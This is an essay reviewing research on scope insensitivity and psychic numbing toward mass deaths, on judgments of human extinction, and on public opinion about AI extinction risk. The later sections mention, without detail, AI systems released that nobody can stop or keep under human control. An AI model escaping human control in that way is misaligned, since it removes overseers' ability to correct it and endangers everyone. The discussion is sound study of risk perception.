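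A tight budget is therefore a good explanation when the gift for the smaller problem already uses up much of the money. Researchers disagree about whether this applies to surveys. Lopes and Kipperberg cite the objection that typical offers are far too small for wealth to limit them, and the reply that households have little to spare because most of their spending is fixed in the short run. Fixed spending can explain why the Atlanta shoppers did not offer a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, but it hardly explains why their median offer didn't rise at all.

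Diminishing marginal value is another possible reason for a weak response. In a study of giant pandas that Lopes and Kipperberg describe, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of land, but almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. This makes sense if 200 hectares are enough for the pandas. But a hundredth child is in just as much danger, and has just as much to lose, when the other ninety-nine are safe, even though the donor may get less satisfaction from each further rescue.

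Preferences can also be consistent and have an upper limit. Suppose someone would pay 100 × N/(N + 10) dollars to save N people. They would pay $9 for one person, $44 for eight and $91 for a hundred, but only ten cents more for a million than for ten thousand. An economist who tested scope sensitivity with the two largest numbers would find an almost flat response. Someone whose response was equally flat between one child and eight would have to reach their limit at the first child, which is much harder to defend.

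A limit on payment is also easier to defend than a limit on how much lives matter. If the same formula measured moral importance, saving ten people for certain would score 50 and a 49% chance of saving a million would score 49, so anyone following the formula would have to save the ten.

Neither a budget nor an upper limit can explain why someone would pay less to save more people. If a donor would give $20 to save Ann but only $12 to save Ann and seven other children, the donor values saving the other seven at minus $8. Paying less could be reasonable if the donor doubted the larger programme would work, but not if both rescues were equally certain.

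They also can't explain preferences that reverse when people see two cases together, as Kogut and Ritov found with one child and a group. Seeing both cases can reasonably change a judgment when it provides information, such as whether 2,000 birds is a lot. But everyone already knows that eight children are more than one. (Different people made the separate and joint decisions, so some of them may have been consistent.)

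Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, argued that we can criticise how someone uses a sacrifice they had no duty to make. He considered someone who could save either one stranger or five, making a heroic personal sacrifice in both cases. If they save only the one, we can criticise them as we would if they took the same risk to rescue a trivial object instead of a person. The argument can be used against a donor's claim that charity is optional and that nobody can complain about how they give.

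### Whether a feeling can be too weak

Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that a fitting emotion must also have the right strength, so slight shame about something very shameful is not fitting. Strength, for Mason, includes how the emotion feels, how much it holds a person's attention and how much it moves them to act. Fitting emotions aren't always good to have. A recently widowed parent might do better not to feel all the grief the death merits, because that much grief could harm the children.

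In *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, Fritz (2023) imagines hearing that a hurricane is about to destroy his hometown, probably killing many of his closest friends and relatives, and feeling only a twinge of fear. That is clearly too little. Feeling nothing can't be better, so Fritz concludes that the absence of an emotion can be unfitting too. But his example involves people close to him, so it doesn't establish how much anyone should feel about strangers. He also leaves open whether the standard varies from person to person.

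Nobody could make their sorrow proportional to a genocide by feeling a fixed amount for each death. Slovic puts the number killed in Rwanda in 1994 at 800,000. Feeling one minute of sorrow for each of them would take about eighteen months without sleep, and a person who tried would be no use to the survivors. Fritz accepts that people with limited capacities inevitably miss many fitting emotions, often through no fault of their own. On his view, numbness about Rwanda could be a real shortcoming even if nobody deserves blame for it.

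In *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, Lovett and Riedener (2019) assume that people should care about things in proportion to how much they matter, and that each person can care only a limited amount. The most a person may care about one thing therefore depends on its share of everything that matters in the world. On this view, saving one woman from starvation is a little less important if millions of others are starving, so the feeling that saving her is a drop in the bucket is partly right.

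This defence justifies feeling little about a single death, but not feeling equally about large and small disasters. A person who divides 100 units of feeling between a disaster that killed eight people and one that killed 8,000 can give the smaller one at most about 0.1 units if the feelings are to be proportionate. Lovett and Riedener also offer a looser version, in which feelings may be out of proportion by up to some fixed factor. If that factor is four, a disaster a thousand times as bad would still merit at least 250 times as much feeling. They consider it a mistake to save 75% of a small population instead of 25% of a much larger one when this saves fewer lives, because what matters is the share of the whole world's population that is saved.

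Some philosophers reject proportion as a standard. Pettigrove (2022) challenges it with the examples of love, ambition and forgiveness. Robert Adams rejects the thesis that a virtuous person always loves the better of two goods more, according to the review of *A Theory of Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Parents who love their own child more than a kinder child next door don't seem to be making a mistake. That example is a reason to allow for personal ties, but it doesn't explain why someone should feel the same about five dead strangers as about ten thousand.

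People seem to expect their sadness to grow with the number of victims. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes an experiment in which some participants read a summary of a news story and predicted how sad the full article would make them. They predicted more sadness for 10,000 deaths than for five. Others read the full article and were equally sad whether it reported five deaths or 10,000. The first group's predictions were wrong, whether or not sadness ought to grow with the number of deaths.

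### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks people should rely less on empathy. In *Against Empathy*, Bloom (2014) uses "empathy" to mean feeling another person's pain, as distinct from understanding what they think. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* reports that he recommends compassion instead, a more distant concern for others. He objects to empathy partly because it is easy to empathise with a baby who has fallen down a well but hard to feel the pain of the billions whose lives climate change will ruin, according to The American Scholar's *Against Empathy*, a review of his later book. If so, people who follow their empathy will neglect the larger group.

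*Empathy, Anger and Richness of Life* (2017) notes that Bloom's case against empathy is mainly practical and less absolute than his slogans suggest. Empathy could be a bad guide to action and still be a fitting response to someone in pain.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that empathy can't take in large numbers of people, but reply that people can choose whose feelings to imagine, so reason can partly correct for empathy's biases. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, argues that empathy is a virtue and not a fixed trait. Both replies work better against the bias towards people who are close or similar to us than against the problem of numbers, because a person can decide to imagine the life of a stranger in Sudan but can't do it 800,000 times.

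Taurek used empathy to justify his refusal to count people. He wrote that he empathised with each of the six people who needed the drug, and that his concern came from realising how much each person's fate meant to that person. Bloom would consider this a good example of how empathy misleads. But we can agree with Taurek that each death matters because of what that person loses, and still count the people.

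### Which patterns are mistakes

Paying less to save eight children than to save one of them is a mistake on nearly any view, provided the donor believes both rescues will work. Parfit would count eight losses instead of one, and even Taurek gives no reason to favour the single child. A donor is also inconsistent if they prefer the single child in one setting and the group in another without having learned anything new in between.

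Someone can defend the judgment that a million deaths are no worse than one only if they fully accept Taurek's view and would flip a coin between saving one life and saving fifty, which most people wouldn't do. Most of Dickert and colleagues' participants in Vienna endorsed aid in proportion to need, so they can't use this defence if they later ignore the numbers.

Donations that rise slowly with the number of victims, or level off once they strain the donor's budget, are often defensible. Giving the same amount for eight children as for one is much harder to defend when the sums are small and each child needs separate help.

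Anyone with a limited capacity to feel will inevitably have feelings that grow slowly as the number of deaths rises. If the feelings don't grow at all, they may be unfitting, but that may be nobody's fault. People can still avoid the mistake of concluding from a lack of feeling that the deaths don't matter much.

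## How people judge human extinction

Derek Parfit thought that if a disaster killed everyone alive, the deaths would be the smaller part of the loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He wrote that most people believe the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

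His reason was that much of human history may still be to come. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of this possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. That history might resume after a war that left some survivors, but not after one that killed everyone.

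Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of humanity's highest achievements, which Parfit expected in future centuries.

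### The last one per cent

If eight billion people are alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million deaths. The table shows how much those 80 million deaths add to total concern on three of the curves described earlier.

| Curve | Concern at 99% | Concern at 100% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 7.92 billion | 8 billion | 1% |
| Square root | 88,994 | 89,443 | 0.5% |
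| Logarithm | 32.88 | 32.90 | 0.04% |

Someone who counts every death equally would find the difference between peace and the 99% war 99 times as large as the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone. It is about 200 times as large on the square-root curve and more than 2,000 times as large on the logarithmic curve. The steeper curve that Slovic drew for threatened groups gives the last 80 million deaths only slightly more weight. With an exponent of 1.2, they add only 1.2% to the total. The exponent would have to be about 69 for them to outweigh all the deaths before them.

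Extinction can therefore be uniquely bad, meaning that the last step is worse than everything before it, only if something other than present deaths matters, such as the loss of future generations. Numbing to death counts can't by itself explain why people don't see extinction as uniquely bad, because a person who felt the full weight of all eight billion deaths, and thought of nothing else, would still disagree with Parfit.

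Numbing about future generations could matter, but only among people who think to count them. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), a study of public attitudes, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity could have 10^16, or ten million billion, lives ahead of it. Suppose that concern depends on all the lives lost, including those that never begin, and that humanity would recover fully from the 99% war. On a square-root curve, extinction would then score 100 million and the 99% war 89,000, so the difference between the two would be by far the greater one, as Parfit thought. On a logarithmic curve, extinction would score 53 and the 99% war 33. The difference between peace and the 99% war would again be greater, because a logarithm flattens even a loss as large as extinction.

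### Philosophers who disagree with Parfit

Some philosophers think that extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse. Roberts (2025) describes this position in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. What matters, on this view, is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Roberts expresses the view by adapting a line from the philosopher Jan Narveson: we should favour making people happy but, with some restrictions, be neutral about making happy people.

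On this view, how future people's lives go matters if they are going to exist, so we have reason not to leave them a ruined planet. But if they never exist, we have failed nobody. The war that kills everyone would then be worse than the 99% war only because it kills another 80 million people.

The disagreement is clearer if humanity dies out peacefully because everyone freely decides not to have children. On the neutral view, nothing terrible would have happened, while a classical utilitarian would think nearly all the happiness that could ever have existed had been lost. Neutrality has a problem too, because its simplest form implies that creating someone whose life is nothing but pain is also neutral. Roberts accepts that the position needs restrictions to be credible.

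Handfield's *A good exit* argues that extinction need not be utterly catastrophic, partly because it is inevitable. The stars will eventually go out, so humanity can only choose whether to go extinct sooner or later. Whenever extinction comes, it will seriously harm the last generations, because many of the projects they care about need successors to continue them. Handfield considers this the most powerful reason to prolong the species, but it is mainly a reason for those generations. There may even come a time when ending sooner would be better from an impartial point of view.

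Parfit's argument concerns how much good would come before humanity ends, so the inevitability of extinction does little to weaken it. Everyone dies, but a person who dies at 20 usually loses more than one who dies at 90. Handfield accepts this about individuals, saying that death harms people when it deprives them of benefits. The dispute with Parfit is over whether humanity can lose something in the same way when the people who would have benefited are never born.

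### Asking people to compare

Schubert wrote in a Practical Ethics blog post about the research, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), that people often cited Parfit's prediction about what most people think, but nobody had tested it. The published paper reports 2,507 participants in total from the British public, the American public and British students.

In the first study, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. On a seven-point scale, they felt strongly that people need to prevent it (an average of 6.0), and they leaned towards thinking that reducing the risk should take funding priority over areas such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 is the midpoint). They expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51).

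The main experiment, with 1,251 British participants, used a slightly different version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted them as finding extinction uniquely bad if they chose the second.

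"The Psychology of Existential Risk" replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. This also makes it easier to agree with Parfit, because a catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes only four times as many deaths as then killing the survivors, instead of 99 times as many.

Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. The last described a very good future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even after the 80% catastrophe. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the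 share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

As Parfit expected, a clear majority of those who read the standard version, in every sample, thought the difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe was greater than the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction. All the other versions raised the share who agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater, though the rise for sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance among Americans.

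These shares exclude everyone who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order, including a third of the students who read the standard version. Excluding people after they have read different texts can distort a comparison, but it makes little difference here. Among all the British participants, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future.

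A final study recruited 71 people who thought the most important cause was reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They came from online groups on the subject and from the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of the 28 who read the standard version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that people can understand the question. The result can't show that this judgment led them to take up the cause, because many of them had probably come across Parfit's argument through these groups.

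The American and student samples are replications by the original team. No outside team appears to have published one.

### Why most people disagree with Parfit

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and so neglect what would come afterwards. If they are right, the problem is almost the opposite of psychic numbing, because compassion for the dying distracts people from the larger loss.

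The zebra version fits this explanation, since people presumably feel less compassion for zebras than for humans. But people are also used to thinking of animals as species that need protection. They may value zebras mainly as a species and humans mainly as individuals, in which case the result is weak evidence about compassion.

The reminder is better evidence that people neglect the future, because it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Participants may also have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still thought the 80% catastrophe made the greater difference. They had just read that extinction would leave humanity no future, so neglect is unlikely to explain all their answers.

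Some participants may hold the considered view that only existing people count. Anyone who held it consistently would give the same answer no matter how happy later generations would be, but most people's answers changed. When the future was very good, only 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans still put more weight on the first 80% of deaths than on the last 20%, so those figures are a rough upper limit on how many hold the view firmly.

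Other surveys also suggest that most people aren't neutral about creating happy people. In *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), participants considered it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated this finding in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, had only weak confidence in it because he expected the answers to depend on which populations people could choose between. The economist Dean Spears found that people were on average more likely to choose an option if its population was larger, but that answers varied with the question. When Schubert and colleagues asked their first American sample whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.5 out of 7, barely above the midpoint.

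People could also value future lives, but much less than present ones. With 10^16 lives ahead, though, the discount would have to be enormous. The 80% catastrophe kills 4.8 billion more people than killing the remaining 20% would, but the lost future would outweigh that difference even if each future life counted for only one two-millionth of a present life. Participants saw no such figures, however, and few would have come up with them unprompted.

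A more ordinary explanation is that people doubt the future will be very good. Someone who expects the future to hold as much misery as happiness has little reason to regret losing it, even after thinking carefully about the long term. This would explain why describing a very good future had a much larger effect than the reminder alone. It would also make many answers to the standard version reasonable, given what people expect.

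People may also care how long humanity lasts, apart from how many people live or how happy they are. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a study that Coleman, Caviola and colleagues presented at a conference, found that people preferred a world with a million people at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both.

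Participants may also have understood the scenario differently from the researchers. The standard version never mentions recovery, so a reader could reasonably suppose that losing 80% of people would wreck civilisation for good, or lead to extinction a few generations later. Most of the future would then be lost in the 80% catastrophe, and someone who shared all of Parfit's values could judge the difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe to be the greater one. The reminder and very good future versions both mention recovery, so part of their effect may come from correcting this assumption. The very good future version adds, for extinction alone, that all human knowledge and culture will be lost forever. A cleaner experiment would tell one group only that humanity recovers, and ask another how likely they think recovery is.

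### Where extinction ranks among other problems

People can disagree with Parfit and still think extinction is important. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 2,147 people in five studies, four in the United States and one in China. In the three studies that included the question, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad.

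In the first of these studies, 185 Americans said what share of global income the world should spend on reducing the risk. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought it spends now. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an earlier survey, also found that people tended to want the government to give more priority to preventing extinction. But these answers are a poor measure of willingness to pay, because participants were deciding how to use the world's money and had nothing to weigh the expense against. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment with real money at stake, but "extinction" in it only means that players lose their own bonus.

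When Coleman and colleagues had another 251 Americans rank eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. People disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue. Its rankings had a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with the 2.3 expected if every position from first to eighth had been equally common, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

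Participants saw extinction as a real possibility. The median estimate of the chance that it happens within about a century was 5% in both American surveys that reported a median without any intervention, and 15% in China. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be to become society's very highest priority, the 185 Americans gave a median of 30% and the Chinese participants 40%.

A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and a 30% chance is an expected loss of 2.4 billion. Both figures leave out future generations, so the view that only existing people count can't explain why people set the threshold so high. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a similar point about money. It notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth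 $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

Some people's answers are also inconsistent. Among the 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But 71% said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate to justify that priority. At least a third must have given both answers.

In a further experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely a risk to the whole world would have to be to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which lowered the median threshold for the world from 20% to 9.5%. That is still far too high for anyone who multiplies deaths by probability. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain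 should do the same for the world at a risk of 0.0125%. A higher threshold would be consistent with this reasoning only if even the certain loss of a million people didn't deserve top priority. Participants therefore showed scope insensitivity about present deaths even after thinking about the smaller disaster.

The lower threshold had no statistically significant effect on people's priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring current issues such as health care) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it. In another experiment, some of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The training barely changed the threshold or the priority rating, but it lowered the median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

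Coleman and colleagues' untrained groups answered much the same question differently, which gives some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. In the city experiment, the group that skipped the city question averaged 0.54, slightly in favour of preventing extinction, while the untrained group in the other experiment averaged −0.68. One difference is that everyone in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill the whole world's population if it happened. If that accounts for the gap, a vivid description of the stakes may change people's priorities more than an arithmetic lesson does.

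People may also hold back because they doubt that anything would work. Of the 185 Americans, 92% thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask by how much. In the ranking study, participants rated governments at 5.8 out of 7 for their ability to reduce the risk meaningfully, and typical citizens at only 3.0.

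## Whether numbing explains the response to AI extinction risk

Several people who fear that AI could kill everyone have suggested numbing as one reason why others do so little about it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that raising a possible death toll from ten million to a hundred million doesn't make people ten times as determined to prevent it, but "adds one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over." He relied mainly on the familiar surveys about birds, lakes and wilderness, with a few about human lives, and none of them involved AI or extinction. In one of the surveys about human lives, Carson and a co-author raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, and the amount people offered to pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

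Yudkowsky was describing concern that grows slowly, roughly like a logarithm, but writers close to Slovic say that concern falls. Quist's article for The Arithmetic of Compassion, *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, discusses a 2019 book by the journalist Bryan Walsh that covers AI and seven other threats, such as asteroids and pandemics. The article includes the claim that "our empathy actually erodes as potential death tolls grow", and cites as evidence Slovic's finding that sympathy can begin to fade when a second needy person appears. That finding comes from experiments with one, two or eight children, and the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's study found no significant fall.

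The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied scope insensitivity to the people who build AI. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a list he drafted in 2018 and published some years later, considers developers who release a system without realising that nobody will be able to stop it. Critch argued that without rigorous methods they would have to judge the danger by intuition, which is insensitive to orders of magnitude, and that such risks are therefore "liable to be either overestimated or underestimated". Numbing predicts only underestimation. Critch cited four studies of how people value public goods, reasoning that preventing a global catastrophe is a public good too. One of them appears to be Carson's 1997 review, which argued that most surveys find sensitivity to size. Also, a developer who misjudges whether a system is controllable has made a technical mistake, and surveys of how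 people value lakes and pandas provide very little evidence about mistakes of that kind.

Campaigners also use the argument. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, argues in its guide *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should matter as much as the certain death of 80 million people. The guide offers no data on how people respond to AI, and scope insensitivity is only one of more than a dozen obstacles it lists.

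### Worry, priority, dread and action

In late 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about the risk, so we need to check whether people respond weakly to it before explaining why. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About 77% wanted AI companies to slow down, or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

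Other polls from the same month had similar results. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Wording probably matters, because when YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without mentioning AI, only 41% were concerned and 14% were very concerned.

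These answers measure stated concern, which people can express without giving anything up, and the question brings up the end of humanity for them. Concern looks lower when people have to say which problems matter most. In July, Gallup (2026) asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned the advancement of computers or technology. In late October, the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

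A low place on such a list is weak evidence of numbing, because people tend to name what is in the news or what they expect a government to fix. Cancer and other diseases were also below 1% in Gallup's July survey, but that doesn't mean Americans are indifferent to cancer.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked the same 3,008 registered voters, in May and June, about both likelihood and priority. Of these, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of those surveyed said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

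The title overstates this, since someone who ranks AI third still cares about it. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two issues, then about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% who put AI in their top two are about 5% of those who didn't think extinction likely. Rounding makes both percentages rough, but people who expected AI to end humanity were apparently not much more likely than others to make it a top issue.

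Numbing in Slovic's sense is mainly about *felt dread*, which these polls barely measure. In June, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, the same share as in 2023. When Public First asked Americans about their feelings towards AI, they chose curiosity more often than any other emotion. Neither question was about extinction, though, and a person can be curious about a chatbot and still dread what later systems might do. People who tell a pollster that they are very concerned about human survival may feel nothing soon afterwards, or they may lie awake worrying. Researchers would have to ask directly about these feelings.

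Evidence about *action* is also hard to interpret. After the November midterms, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres had been a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Those votes were connected with AI, but they don't show that people were acting on extinction risk. Small protests and low donations would not prove indifference either. Smith and colleagues' British donors gave far more once an appeal had asked them to, so we would need to know how many people had been asked to protest or donate.

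People say they are concerned about AI extinction risk and support regulation, but they rank it low among their priorities. Whether this response is too muted depends on how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who accuses others of a psychological error should first show that those people have the facts wrong. Someone who ignores the risk because they have good reason to think it is negligible isn't numb.

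### What numbing predicts about billions of deaths

Suppose that two AI accidents are equally probable, and that one would kill 8,000 people and the other eight billion, a million times as many. The second would cause a thousand times as much concern on a square-root curve, about 2.5 times as much on a logarithmic curve, and no more on a flat curve. Concern would therefore barely rise from thousands of deaths to billions only if the curve were much flatter than the square root. The payment surveys did find some very flat responses. With the exponent of 0.12 from the Norwegian oil-spill survey, concern would rise about fivefold.

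On all three curves, the larger accident causes at least as much concern as the smaller one. Slow growth therefore can't explain why people would worry about a 1% chance of 8,000 deaths but ignore a 1% chance of everybody dying. There is a stronger case for the numbing hypothesis when problems differ in probability as well as size, as real ones do. A war or a disease may be killing people now, while extinction is only a possibility. The table compares the certain loss of 40,000 lives with a 1% chance of losing eight billion. For each curve, it multiplies the value of the lives by the probability of losing them.

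| Curve | 40,000 deaths for certain | 1% chance of eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 40,000 | 80,000,000 |
| Square root | 200 | 894 |
| Logarithm | 15.3 | 0.33 |
| Flat | 1 | 0.01 |

Someone who counts every life equally would consider the 1% extinction risk 2,000 times as important as the certain loss. On the logarithmic curve, the certain loss matters about 46 times as much as the extinction risk, because the logarithm shrinks eight billion to 33 but leaves the 1% probability unchanged. For the two to matter equally, the probability of extinction would have to be about 46% on the logarithmic curve, but only 0.22% on the square-root curve.

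Severe numbing could therefore produce the low priority that pollsters find, if people ignore most of the difference in the number of deaths but fully account for the difference in probability. Some evidence suggests that they don't fully account for probability. In the comparison from The Argument, voters who thought extinction likely were only slightly more inclined to make AI a priority, and people also responded weakly to probability in earlier experiments on car safety and water purifiers. If people ignored probability altogether, extinction would score 33 on the logarithmic curve, higher than the certain deaths.

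One result in the AP-NORC poll resembles the flat response that severe numbing predicts, but it has other possible explanations. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, even though losing control of AI could kill everyone and losing a job usually doesn't kill anyone. People may want human control of AI for many less drastic reasons. The scale also stops at "extremely important", so someone who thought extinction was vastly worse than unemployment could still give both the same answer.

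Concern can also change when the number of possible victims stays the same. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. Extinction meant the death of everyone in both years, so the size of the loss can't explain the difference. Numbing might still keep everybody's concern lower than it would otherwise be, but something else made it rise among liberals.

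Polls can't isolate the effect of scale, because pollsters ask everyone about the same outcome. Coleman and colleagues came closer by having people set separate risk thresholds for a city and for the whole world, but they asked about an unspecified danger. A direct test would compare people's responses to messages about AI that differ only in the number of deaths. Comparing a message about extinction with one about unemployment or fake news would not be enough, because those harms also differ in kind.

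In such an experiment, participants might read that an AI system has a 1% chance of causing an accident within ten years that would kill 8,000, 8 million or 8 billion people. All three versions would need to give the same cause, source and proposed remedy. They would also need to put participants in equal danger, because otherwise only the largest accident would be certain to kill them. Researchers could do this by including everyone in the participant's neighbourhood among the dead in all three versions. Other participants would read the same messages with the probability changed to 0.1% or 10%, to show whether people respond more to probability than to scale.

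Afterwards, participants would rate their dread, rank the problem against others, and decide how much of a real payment to give to an organisation working on it. The payment should be large enough that few people give all of it, to avoid the ceiling effect that complicated the replication with 1,835 people.

Each thousandfold increase in deaths would add the same amount of concern if concern grew logarithmically, and would multiply it by about 32 if concern grew with the square root of deaths. If concern jumped only at eight billion deaths, the reason might be that extinction also prevents future generations. A fourth version, in which a few million people survive and rebuild, could test this. Each group would need about 1,570 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions.

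### What a person's own survival is worth

Anyone who hears about a risk of human extinction could be killed by it, whereas the people in the experiments on famine in Darfur and oil on the Norwegian coast were safe. People can therefore want to prevent extinction to save their own lives, even if they feel nothing for billions of strangers.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to measure how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and can expect to prevent one death. At that rate, which Charles Jones used in his work on AI risk, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person.

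Few people have $100,000 to spare, so this is not a prediction of what they would pay. But even a policy that cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 to each person it protected. That comes to $3.4 trillion for about 340 million Americans, without counting any benefit to foreigners or people not yet born. Even a completely selfish country would have good reason to adopt the policy if it cost less than that.

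These amounts are smaller if the danger is far off, but they aren't trivial. If the danger is 30 years away and people value a future benefit 3% less for each year they have to wait, removing a 1% risk would be worth about $41,000. That figure would be lower for a 75-year-old, who would probably have died by then, and higher for someone with young children.

Weak feeling for billions of other people therefore can't fully explain why someone neglects a risk they take seriously. Even a person who cared about nobody else would have a strong reason to want it reduced. PauseAI relies on much the same point when it advises its supporters to remind people who seem unmoved by the end of the world that humanity includes their friends, their family and themselves.

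However, the drinking-water survey suggests that people neglect the size of risks to themselves too. The larger risk in that survey was 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people. At $10 million per life, removing it would be worth about $24,300 a year to each person who drank the water, but people offered $15.23. Removing the smaller risk, four in a million, would be worth $40, and they offered $3.78. Even with a generous allowance for inflation since the survey, $15.23 is far below $24,300. If people treat AI risk the same way, they may hardly distinguish a 1% chance of dying from a 0.01% chance. That would be scope insensitivity to the size of a probability, which can occur without numbing to the suffering of others.

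Critch suggests optimism bias as another reason developers might neglect their own safety. Many studies have found that people think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, divorce or have a car accident. It is harder to be optimistic in this way about extinction, because everyone would die. Critch answers that developers might think their own system is safer than other companies' systems, or expect it to harm some people but never themselves.

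Yudkowsky thought that people might also think about extinction in a different way, as if it belonged to a "separate magisterium" where ordinary concerns no longer apply. He described people who would never hurt a child but who say of extinction that "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive". Someone thinking this way might not connect the end of humanity with their own death. But he was describing people he had come across, and such views are probably uncommon, since most people in Coleman and colleagues' surveys thought extinction would be bad.

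### Other reasons for doing little

The simplest alternative is that people don't believe AI is likely to kill them. In the poll by The Argument, most voters did not call extinction likely. A person who puts the chance at one in a million has a selfish reason to spend only $10 on preventing it. Disbelief could explain a lot of inaction, but not why a quarter of voters called extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two issues, unless they used "likely" in a fairly weak sense.

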